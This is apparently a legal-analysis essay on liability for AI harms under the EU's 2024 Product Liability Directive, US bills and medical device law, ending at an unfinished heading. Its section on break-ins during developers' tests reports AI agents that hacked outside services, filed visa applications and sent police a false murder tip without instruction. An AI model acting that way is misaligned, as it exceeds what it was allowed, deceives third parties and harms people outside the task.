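*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions that a manufacturer might avoid such liability because, on one reading, a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning is beyond its manufacturer's control. That reading is hard to defend, because a manufacturer keeps legal control for as long as it can supply updates, even if it can't predict any of the chatbot's answers.

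The recital leaves two matters open. Because it follows a sentence about learning after sale, the company behind version 2 could argue that it doesn't cover a frozen network whose errors were present from the start. Read literally, the recital also makes the manufacturer liable for any unexpected behaviour that causes harm, whereas the binding articles still require a defect. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) takes a middle position, that a hazardous ability to learn could itself be the defect.

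### Three yardsticks for one missed tumour

The directive does not specify how to measure the safety of a system that is usually right. Courts could compare the scan program with a careful human, with the best rival system, or with an acceptable overall error rate, and the result depends on which standard they choose.

| Yardstick | Question for the court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A careful human | Would a careful radiologist have seen this tumour? | Defective |
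| The best rival system | Does a comparable program miss fewer tumours? | Depends on the rival |
| The overall error rate | Does the program miss few enough tumours overall? | Probably not defective, at 4% against 8% |

The human yardstick matches what most people would say about the case. A patient surely expects a machine that looks for tumours to see one that any doctor would see. But the yardstick counts only the mistakes that radiologists would not have made. Suppose that out of 1,000 tumours, radiologists miss 80 and the program misses 40, and that radiologists would have caught 10 of the program's 40. Both miss the other 30, so the program finds 50 that radiologists would have overlooked. The company pays for the 10, and the 50 do not reduce what it owes. A hospital that uses only radiologists usually pays only for careless misses.

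An American article summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering strict products liability for the age of AI* argues that treating every failure as a defect imposes a "perfection tax", because it penalises measures meant to reduce harm. The article proposes defining a defect as a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations. This definition does not demand perfection, but our patient could still argue that missing a large, bright tumour is such a malfunction.

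Comparing a product with its rivals gives companies a reason to keep up with the field. If the best competing program misses 2% of cases, one that misses 4% looks poor. But under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists or appears later. The patient would need further evidence, such as that the rival's method was available and easy to adopt. Comparison is also a poor test when every product on the market has the same weakness.

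Of the three, the overall error rate is the fairest measure of the technology as a whole. Buiten (2023) argues in *Product Liability for Defective AI* that courts will have to determine an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems. But an average can hide a group of patients for whom the program is dangerous. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tumours are in people with scarred lungs, and the program misses 22 of those and 18 of the other 900. The total is still 40, or 4%. If radiologists miss only 12 of the 100, people with scarred lungs are worse off with the program, even though it is twice as good on average.

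Courts can also ask what the company would have had to give up to prevent the error. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test, and Buiten proposes a version based on the AI's design. Suppose the company could have run version 1's simple rule as a backup, so that any big, bright spot gets a mark even if the network doesn't mark it. If this would catch 5 of the 40 missed tumours and add 50 false marks in 10,000 scans, leaving out the backup looks hard to justify. If no such fix existed, the company would have a much better defence.

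European courts have disagreed about whether they may weigh costs in this way. According to Wagner, Germany's Federal Court of Justice uses the risk-utility test for design defects, while France's Court of Cassation has refused to balance risks and benefits for medicines. The European Law Institute expects the dispute to last until the EU's Court of Justice resolves it. The institute adds that a court can judge a program by how it behaves, without comparing it with hypothetical "correct code". It also warns against inferring a defect from harm alone, because errors in software are largely unavoidable.

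The risk-utility test seems the most useful of these approaches for AI, because it focuses on a particular kind of error and a particular remedy. It also makes strict liability less strict, because a court that asks which precautions were worth their cost does much of what it would do in a negligence case. For this reason, Wagner describes product liability as a hybrid of strict liability and negligence.

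### *Boston Scientific*: defect as a statistical risk

The EU's Court of Justice has already treated a raised risk of failure as a defect. *Boston Scientific* (2015) concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer had found through its quality controls that a component might fail, and Michelmores' *What constitutes a defective product* puts the risk of failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level. Surgeons replaced devices that nobody had shown to be faulty, and German health insurers claimed the costs.

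The court held that if products in the same series have a potential defect, a national court may classify any one of them as defective without proof that it has the defect. The judges based this on the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", in a passage Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Don't skip a beat*. They also held, as Pinsent Masons reported, that the cost of an operation needed to overcome the defect counts as damage caused by personal injury.

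Lawyers immediately disagreed about how far the ruling went. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining devices with a higher risk of early failure, but asked whether national courts would go further. Hunton regretted in *European court ruling on product liability* that the wording seemed to cover all products. Recital 30 of the 2024 Directive now allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital mentions life-sustaining medical devices when introducing this rule but does not expressly limit the rule to them.

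Both sides could use this in the scan case. All copies of version 2 have the same weights, so they are a production series, and one proven defect would help every other patient whose scan the program read. But the pacemakers were far worse than normal, while the scan program is twice as good as radiologists, so the company could argue that the program has no abnormal potential for damage. The patient's best answer would be to narrow the comparison and show that the program misses tumours like hers abnormally often.

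### From a plausible claim to a presumption

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, but the directive lightens it in stages.

The patient first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her scan, her later diagnosis and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was easy to see would probably be enough. If she then requests it, the court must order the company under Article 9 to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The company may have to compile documents specially, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form.

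Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or restricting who attends a hearing. The company can also request evidence from the patient, such as her medical records, if it shows why it needs them. Even so, Article 9 lets patients obtain evidence from the company, whereas *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the AI Act's documentation rules give access only to public authorities.

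If the company does not disclose what it is required to, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. The recitals' example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

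Article 10(4) covers cases where the evidence is available but too hard to use. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite disclosure and shows that they are likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the technologies complex enough to cause such difficulties. The claimant must argue that the difficulties exist, but she doesn't have to prove them or explain how the AI system works. The directive gives no figure for "likely", though the word clearly means less than the high probability that many national courts demand.

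All these presumptions are rebuttable. They also help establish what a product does more than how safe it must be. If the company discloses that version 2 misses 4% of tumours, the judge must still decide, without the help of a presumption, whether 4% is safe enough. The European Law Institute similarly notes that a court can recognise an obvious malfunction only if it has some idea of what the product should never do.

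### The same claim against versions 1 and 2

Suppose first that the hospital used version 1. The company discloses the code and the written requirements, and the patient's expert finds that the program should mark spots with a brightness of 60 or more, but a developer typed 80. The patient's tumour measured 70. The expert corrects the number and runs the program again, and the mark appears. This proves both the defect and its link to the missing mark, so the patient needs no presumption.

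Version 1 would be harder to challenge if its code matched its requirements and the tumour wasn't round enough for the rule. The patient would then have to argue that the rule itself was unsafe. The reason for an error is easier to find in ordinary software, but the court would still need a standard for how many errors are too many, just as it would for a neural network.

With version 2, the expert can also rerun the scan, and because the weights are frozen, the network misses the tumour again. This proves the program made the error but doesn't explain why. The most useful documents are likely to be test results for different kinds of tumour, descriptions of the training scans, and complaints from other hospitals. They might show that the network misses 3% of most kinds of tumour but 20% of those that touch the chest wall, as hers did.

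Her lawyer would probably start with the presumption for obvious malfunctions, since any radiologist would have seen the tumour. The company would reply that occasional misses are part of the normal operation of a program with a published error rate. A judge could reasonably accept either argument. The lawyer would then invoke Article 10(4), arguing that the chest-wall figures make a defect likely and that the network's complexity prevents her from proving more. To rebut the presumption, the company might show that radiologists miss such tumours just as often, or that no workable design would have done better.

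The patient also has to prove that the defect harmed her. The company might blame the radiologist's glance, but under Article 13 a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The European Law Institute explains that national law determines whether the missing mark counts as a legal cause when a person made the final decision. The patient must also address whether treatment nine months earlier would have helped, a medical question unrelated to AI. The presumptions on causation could help her with both questions.

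The 2024 Directive thus uses the same words for both versions but helps the patient more against version 2, where she needs more help. *All Agents Created Equal?*, an article on the directive's 2022 draft, studies whether such formally neutral laws influence a company's choice between explicit rules and machine learning. A company that keeps poor test records would have some reason to prefer explicit rules, because it would struggle to rebut a presumption about a network.

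### Products built on another company's model

With version 3, the patient can sue the model's developer as well as the seller of the scan program. Under Article 8, the seller is liable for the whole product, but the developer is liable only if a defect in the model made the scan program defective. If both are liable, the patient can claim her full compensation from either, and the one that pays can try to recover money from the other under national law. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

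The developer has a defence that the seller lacks. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The developer would argue that its model worked as a general model should, and that the seller made the unsafe decision to use it to read chest scans. This argument is strong if the developer never presented the model as fit for medical images. It is weaker if the developer advertised that use, or if the seller tested the model carefully in March and an April update made it miss tumours it had found before. Wagner considers component makers responsible for defects in their own part, "including its interaction with the final product".

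The patient has a practical reason to sue both companies. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, and the seller may know little about how the developer trained or changed the model. If the developer is a defendant, Article 9 applies to the evidence it holds.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. The relevant period includes the time when the product is still under the manufacturer's control. If researchers describe a blind spot two years after the sale, a company that can still update its program will struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about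 the blind spot at the time of sale.

*Development risks defence in the digital age* calls the defence one of the most problematic aspects of adapting product liability to digital products. A company that sells a neural network for reading medical scans knows that the network will sometimes fail in unpredicted ways, but not which scans it will get wrong. *Revised EU directive could protect against some AI risks* (2026), a reader's letter in The Irish Times, argues that nobody can guarantee the correctness of AI systems or fully test them beforehand. A company could cite this as proof that the defect was undiscoverable, but a patient could cite the same statement as proof that everyone knew of the danger.

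Courts faced a similar problem with infected blood under the 1985 Directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but no test could yet identify the infected bags. The English High Court rejected the development risks defence because producers who keep supplying a product despite a known risk do so at their own risk. A Dutch court had accepted the defence in 1999 for blood infected with HIV that the tests of the time could not detect.

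The English reasoning fits AI better, especially alongside recital 32. If ignorance of the particular error were enough, a company could use the defence against almost any claim about a neural network, and the rule on unexpected behaviour would achieve little. Enough testing can also reveal many blind spots. Suppose a network always misses a kind of tumour that makes up a share *p* of all tumours. The chance that *n* randomly chosen test tumours include none of that kind is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a kind that occurs once in 10,000 tumours, the company would need about 30,000 test tumours for a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing that many is expensive, but the defence depends on whether science could discover the error, regardless of the company's budget.

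The defence should therefore rarely succeed when a system is known to make unpredictable errors, though it might still cover a kind of failure that nobody had imagined. In 2013, researchers reported that changes too small for people to notice could make neural networks misread images. Before then, the maker of an image classifier might have had a good case for the defence if such a change caused an error, but the same argument would fail today.

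National law can remove even this possibility. Article 18 lets states keep existing measures that exclude the defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could try to exclude the defence for diagnostic AI, for example, but it would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months.

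### Too heavy for small developers, too weak for victims

Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns companies that the directive widens their liability and shifts burdens of proof, and advises them to build robust documentation systems. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) likewise treats the directive's lower evidentiary thresholds and presumptions as part of a move towards stricter liability. Good records cost a small company proportionately more, and without them it may be unable to rebut a presumption even if its product was safe.

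Januschewsky, the Austrian developer, warns small firms that a faulty update or a missing security update can make them liable for as long as they control their software. The directive also abolishes the old 500-euro threshold for property damage and the option for states to cap a producer's total liability. Lawmakers made one concession, which lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into a larger product agree not to reclaim compensation from that company. This protects small component suppliers, but not a small company that builds version 3 on a large developer's model. That company is liable to the patient for the whole product and may have accepted terms that limit what it can recover from the developer.

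*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in an AI system, even under strict liability. That seems too pessimistic about the 2024 Directive, because Article 10(4) is meant for claimants who can't inspect the system, and the patient in the scan case could succeed with test results alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts, more modestly, that proving a defect in complex, adaptive systems will raise problems of interpretation. The European Law Institute's analysis supports this concern, since the required level of safety is still almost entirely up to national courts. A patient may have to pay for lawyers and experts before anyone can tell her whether a 4% miss rate is lawful.

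Both complaints can be true. A small company can lose because it can't afford to rebut a presumption, and a victim can lose because no court has yet set the standard. The second problem will gradually shrink as courts decide cases. Article 19 requires states to publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must also report on how the directive is working, including whether companies can obtain product liability insurance.

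## Harms that product liability leaves out, and proposals for separate AI liability rules

Under the European Union's 2024 Directive, a patient who proves that a defect in the scan program harmed her gets compensation only if the Directive covers her type of loss. It covers personal injury, which includes a cancer that spread because the program missed it. But an AI system can also cause people to lose a job, their savings or their privacy without injuring them or damaging anything they own.

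### What Article 6 covers

Article 6 lists three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company can't claim for its own losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A broken leg, and wages lost while it heals | Yes |
| Medically certified psychological harm | Yes |
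| A computer used at home and for work | Yes |
| A machine used only for work | No |
| The defective product itself | No |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Deleted files used partly for work | No |
| Leaked medical records | No |
| Money lost without any injury or damage | No |
| Discrimination | No |

A victim who suffers one of the three kinds of damage can recover all resulting material losses, including lost income. Whether she can also recover for pain and suffering depends on national law. Under recital 24, privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss (financial loss that does not result from injury or damage) do not trigger liability by themselves.

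The directive restricts claims for data used at work more than claims for physical property. Suppose a faulty program makes a translator's laptop overheat, destroying the laptop and everything on it. She can claim for the laptop even though she also uses it for clients, because the directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work. She can't claim for a dictionary file that she used both for clients and for her own reading, because any professional use excludes data. The reason given in Recital 22 is the risk of too many lawsuits.

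If an AI assistant sends a patient's medical records to a stranger, the records have not been destroyed or corrupted, so the patient would have to claim under data protection law rather than product liability law. Data protection law has its own right to compensation.

Product liability doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself, even when only one component was at fault. If a car's driving software steers it into a tree, the owner can claim for a broken arm but not for the car. Bertolini argues that this exclusion severely limits lawsuits over AI, because an autonomous machine may be the most expensive thing destroyed in an accident it causes.

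### An agent that loses its user's money

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening websites and filling in forms. Suppose a woman gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay a builder, but it sends 9,000 euros to a fraudster.

She has suffered pure economic loss, so the directive does not help her. The argument that her lost money counts as damage to "any property" under Article 6 is weak, because most pure economic loss is lost money, and recital 24 would then exclude almost nothing. If the loss made her ill with a medically recognised depression, she could claim for her treatment and lost wages, but probably not for the 9,000 euros, which she lost before she became ill.

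Her bank may refuse to pay as well. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses. Her remaining option is a claim under her contract with the company that sold the agent. The 2024 Directive forbids companies to limit their liability by contract, but only for claims under the directive, so the seller can try to cap what it owes for lost money, subject to consumer law on unfair terms.

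### A hiring system that discriminates

Suppose an employer scores job applicants with a program trained on past hiring decisions. It gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, and therefore to many mothers. One of these mothers is well qualified but doesn't get an interview.

The program may well be badly designed, but discrimination alone does not give her a claim under the directive. She can sue the employer under equality law. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find because she has seen only a rejection letter, while the employer has the scores and the developer has the training data. The disclosure rules in Article 9 can't help her because they apply only to claims for damage caused by a defective product.

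The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but it would not entitle a job applicant to compensation from a developer that breached the Act's requirements. To recover anything from the developer, the applicant would normally have to prove carelessness under national law.

### A break-in during the developer's own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the tests were internal cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI had not instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The harm reported that month was small. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) described the compromised data as answers to a benchmark test and added that OpenAI had disclosed breaches of several other public services.

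Anthropic disclosed different incidents in October. One of its internal agents had tried to fill in US State Department visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the department never processed the applications because they were incomplete, and that the tip ended up as spam. If the police had believed the tip and questioned an innocent person, Article 6 would still not have covered the damage to that person's reputation.

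Hugging Face can't claim under the directive, because it is a company and its data were professional. But if an agent under test broke into a photo storage service and deleted a family's only wedding pictures, the lost data would be private and belong to natural persons. The family's claim would then depend on Article 2, which limits the directive to products "placed on the market or put into service".

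Under Article 4, placing a product on the market means first supplying it for distribution, consumption or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Putting a product into service means first using it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before.

The developer would argue that a model under test meets neither definition, because it has not supplied the model to anyone and testing is part of making a product rather than using it. A carmaker that crashes a prototype on a test track has not put the car into service. Recital 26 lists lifts, machinery and medical devices as products that companies may put into service without first placing them on the market, and these are normally first used for the job they were built to do.

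The family would answer that a product can be put into service without being supplied to anyone else. Article 4 counts a company that develops a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer, which would have little effect if the directive applied only to products that had left their developer. On this reading, a company that runs a model in its commercial research is already using it commercially. The family could also cite *Veedfald* (2001), in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the 1985 Directive to a fluid that had ruined a donated kidney, although a Danish public authority had made the fluid for use in its own hospitals.

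The developer's reading seems stronger for a genuine test, because the fluid in *Veedfald* was already being used to treat a patient. The family's reading is more persuasive if staff rely on an agent for real work. Anthropic described the agent behind the visa forms as a "research agent". If it was helping with the company's research rather than taking a test, the company had arguably put it into service.

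Two further issues could decide such a case. The first is whether the product is on the market, since OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards. If a developer already sells the same model with full safeguards, the family could argue that it is, and the developer would reply that the test version is a different product. The second is location, because the definitions also require supply or use in the EU. A developer in San Francisco would argue that it used the agent there, while the family would argue that the use took place wherever the agent acted. No court has ruled on either issue.

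### The AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for victims whom product liability would not help, alongside its draft of the new product liability rules. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* describes the proposal as filling gaps in product liability for harms such as discrimination. The directive would have applied to claims based on fault, and national law would have determined which kinds of harm count.

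Under the proposal, courts hearing these claims could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The proposal also contained a presumption of causation that the company could rebut.

To win against the developer, the applicant has to show that the developer's fault led to her low score and that the score lost her the interview. Suppose she proves that the developer ignored a legal duty to check its training data for bias, that this probably affected her score, and that she lost the interview because of the score. The court would then presume that the missing check caused the low score, and the developer would have to disprove it. She would not have to explain how the neural network produced the score.

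She would still have to prove the fault and the effect of the score. Bertolini therefore thought the presumption was of limited benefit given what claimants had to prove to get it, and expected national courts to rely on rules they already knew. The photo family would have gained even less, because they would have had to show what the developer did wrong in its tests, and the disclosure power covered only high-risk systems. That category depends mostly on a system's use and might not include a general agent under test.

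### Why the Commission withdrew it

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had never agreed on whether the law was necessary. In Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, a liberal MEP called it "profoundly unnecessary" and said many stakeholders believed existing law covered every known case. Axel Voss, the centre-right German MEP in charge of the proposal, replied that the existing law consisted of 27 different national systems.

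The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement was also part of a drive to simplify EU law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October. Voss told Euronews (2025) that the result would be "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech".

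Claims outside product liability therefore depend on the country. German tort law, for example, generally does not compensate pure economic loss caused by mere carelessness, while French law can. The woman who lost 9,000 euros might have a claim against the agent's developer in France but not in Germany. The AI Liability Directive would not have changed this, since it concerned proof rather than which kinds of loss are compensated.

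The liberal MEP's objection is partly right, because each person in these examples has someone to sue. But a right to sue is of little use if the victim can't get the evidence. Bertolini calls the argument over legal gaps a false dichotomy, because general liability rules are flexible enough to cover new harms, but that flexibility makes results harder to predict and different in each country.

In September 2024, Parliament's research service recommended replacing the AI Liability Directive with a regulation on liability for all software, which would have avoided a separate class for AI. A regulation applies directly, so member states would not have had to write their own versions. Courts could also have helped the applicant without first deciding whether a hiring program based on logistic regression counts as AI.

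### Strict liability for high-risk AI

Bertolini's study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, completed in July 2025, compared four options. It rejected withdrawing the proposed directive, because member states would then write their own rules. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. The study judged keeping the proposal unchanged to be even worse, because a weak EU law would obstruct a better one. It found a clear fault rule for high-risk systems acceptable but preferred strict liability.

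Bertolini proposes that people harmed by high-risk systems should not have to prove a defect. A single operator, defined as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, would pay the victim and could then recover money from other companies in the supply chain. With much less to prove, victims would seldom need disclosure orders or presumptions. Operators would cover the cost through insurance and the prices they charge.

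This would greatly help the rejected applicant if the new law counted discrimination as damage. It would help the others less, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying bills, and an agent under test may not yet have any listed use. A law based on the high-risk category would therefore not have covered the incidents that revived the debate in 2026.

### The European Parliament in October 2026

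Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Uuk named Voss, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei among the MEPs who saw a legislative gap after the incidents. They were concerned that neither people nor European businesses were fully protected when AI companies' experiments caused harm.

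Parliament debated the matter on 22 October, and the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a new liability act that also covers development and testing. She compared AI to a phone charger, saying that if one explodes in someone's house, everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

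Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, answered that the EU already had a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin a week earlier.

Neither argument quite addresses the harms that product liability leaves out. The charger comparison covers injuries caused by a defect, and lawmakers have largely settled that case because the 2024 Directive already makes the manufacturer liable. The AI Act may prevent some harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone. Kokalari's side has a better argument about timing, since the new product liability rules had not yet started to apply and no court had shown how far they reach. The drawback of waiting is that the question of how to read "put into service" could take years to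 reach the Court of Justice.

Reviving the 2022 text would mostly help people like the job applicant. Van Sparrentak's version could apply to the break-ins, but it would help a company such as Hugging Face only if it also allowed claims by companies and covered their professional data.

### Hacking by agents under American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking statute, was written for human intruders. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had asked its agents to hack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks the defence of not knowing weakens with every incident, because only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this.

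Civil claims face a different obstacle, the small amount of known damage. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order against further unauthorised access rather than for damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

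Porcaro argues that courts could apply strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, an existing doctrine that traditionally covers work such as blasting. Liability depends on the activity rather than on a product or a sale, so the doctrine could apply to tests. But it has mainly compensated physical harm and is a poor fit for stolen benchmark answers.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are also investigating. They warn that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour, rather than on its design environment and managers' decisions, risk building the company's defence for it. That warning matters most in fault-based claims, where the court must identify something people at the company did wrong.

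### The Senate bills and Altman's proposal

Senator Josh Hawley, a co-sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, held a hearing on the break-ins on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he called AI agents "a product" and said that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for serious damage. A day later, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by agents.

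The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its main terms:

- Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was able to hack.
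- The US Attorney General and the attorneys general of the states could take action against both.

Hawley summed up his position at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability. The bill is milder, because a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing, even if its agent broke into a hospital. The bill does solve the problem of intent, since a prosecutor would no longer need to find an employee who wanted the break-in. It would also cover internal tests, because it applies whether or not the developer had sold the agent.

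Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers. Most of the Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The day before, President Trump had obtained a voluntary safety commitment from AI executives that he called "morally binding". Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Both proposals face the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

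Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework. Stanciuc, relying on a Politico report, says it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The description leaves open whether a company would have to be at fault and who could bring a claim.

Altman starts from what a model can do, whereas the EU's high-risk category depends mostly on what a system is for. A model may be able to hack long before anyone sells it or gives it an intended purpose, so a rule based on capability could cover the Hugging Face break-in without any dispute over whether the model was on the market. This would also require a reliable test for that capability, and the companies that test most thoroughly would be the most likely to find that the rule applied to them.

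## Intended purpose: how medical device law takes in AI as software

Medical device law in both the EU and the United States starts from a product's intended purpose. A program that finds tumours and one that sorts holiday photos can run on nearly the same neural network, but only the first is a medical device, because only its maker sells it for a medical use. Officials can therefore regulate AI as software without first defining AI. This approach also gives makers some control over which rules apply, since they write the product descriptions.

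### When software is a medical device in the EU

Under the MDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating a disease. The intended purpose comes from its statements on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the medical evidence). General-purpose software, such as a word processor, is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it to record diagnoses.

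Under the older device rules, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Brain Products* (2012) that equipment for recording brain activity is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. In *Snitem* (2017), under the same rules, it held that a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it does not act directly on the patient's body.

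Companies work out the details using the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), usually called MDCG 2019-11. The group consists of representatives of all EU states, and its guidance is not binding. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), qualification and classification depend almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, whatever technique it uses. The June 2025 revision clarified the guidance on intended purpose and on software built from modules.

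Under the guidance, a company first checks whether its program does more than store, send or search data. The scan program does, because it analyses images. The company then checks whether the program serves individual patients and does so for a medical purpose. Marking suspected tumours on a patient's scan meets both conditions, so all three versions are devices. If the company sold the same code only for counting spots in an anonymous research archive, none would be a device.

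### Rule 11 and the scan program

The MDR has four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and Rule 11 in Annex VIII assigns software to one of them. A manufacturer can normally assess its own class I software, but a notified body must assess software in the higher classes. The class also helps determine whether the AI Act's strict duties apply.

| Software under Rule 11 | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs medical decisions that may cause death or irreversible harm | III |
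| Informs medical decisions that may cause serious harm or surgery | IIb |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Monitors other bodily processes | IIa |
| All other software | I |

The scan program gives information for diagnosis, so it is at least class IIa. Because a missed lung tumour can become incurable and kill the patient, a literal reading of Rule 11 puts the program in class III.

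Under the guidance, the class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is. For a critical condition, software that diagnoses is class III, software that guides the next step is class IIb, and software that only informs is class IIa. The company might argue for class IIb rather than class III because its marks only guide a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis. A notified body could answer that a tired radiologist may not look closely at an unmarked scan. It could also cite an example from the original guidance that puts software for cancer diagnosis in class III, as reported in RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR IVDR new guidance*. Class IIb seems defensible if the instructions require the radiologist to read every scan in full, but class III is the safer answer if they don't.

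The three versions fall into the same class if the company describes them the same way. Rule 11 doesn't put software in a higher risk class because it uses a neural network, though a notified body will want different evidence for a network than for a hand-written rule.

Whatever the device's class, the manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, keep collecting data on the device after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

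### The proposed change to Rule 11

Rule 11 could soon become less strict. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023) would amend the MDR and its counterpart for laboratory diagnostics. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk.

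Lawyers disagree about how the proposal would affect the classification of medical software. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says that almost no medical software is in class I today, but that most of it generally would be under the proposal. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) also expects lower classes. It notes that most apps patients use to manage their own illness are now class IIa, and would no longer need a notified body in class I. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says the amendments confirm that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above.

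The disagreement seems to be about how much software the exceptions to the new class I rule would cover. This matters less for the scan program, because a risk-based rule would keep software for conditions like cancer in a high class, but an app that advises people with mild eczema could lose its outside check entirely. Trevino reports in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the European Parliament's draft report contained more than 130 amendments and that a plenary vote was expected around the new year.

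### The American routes to market

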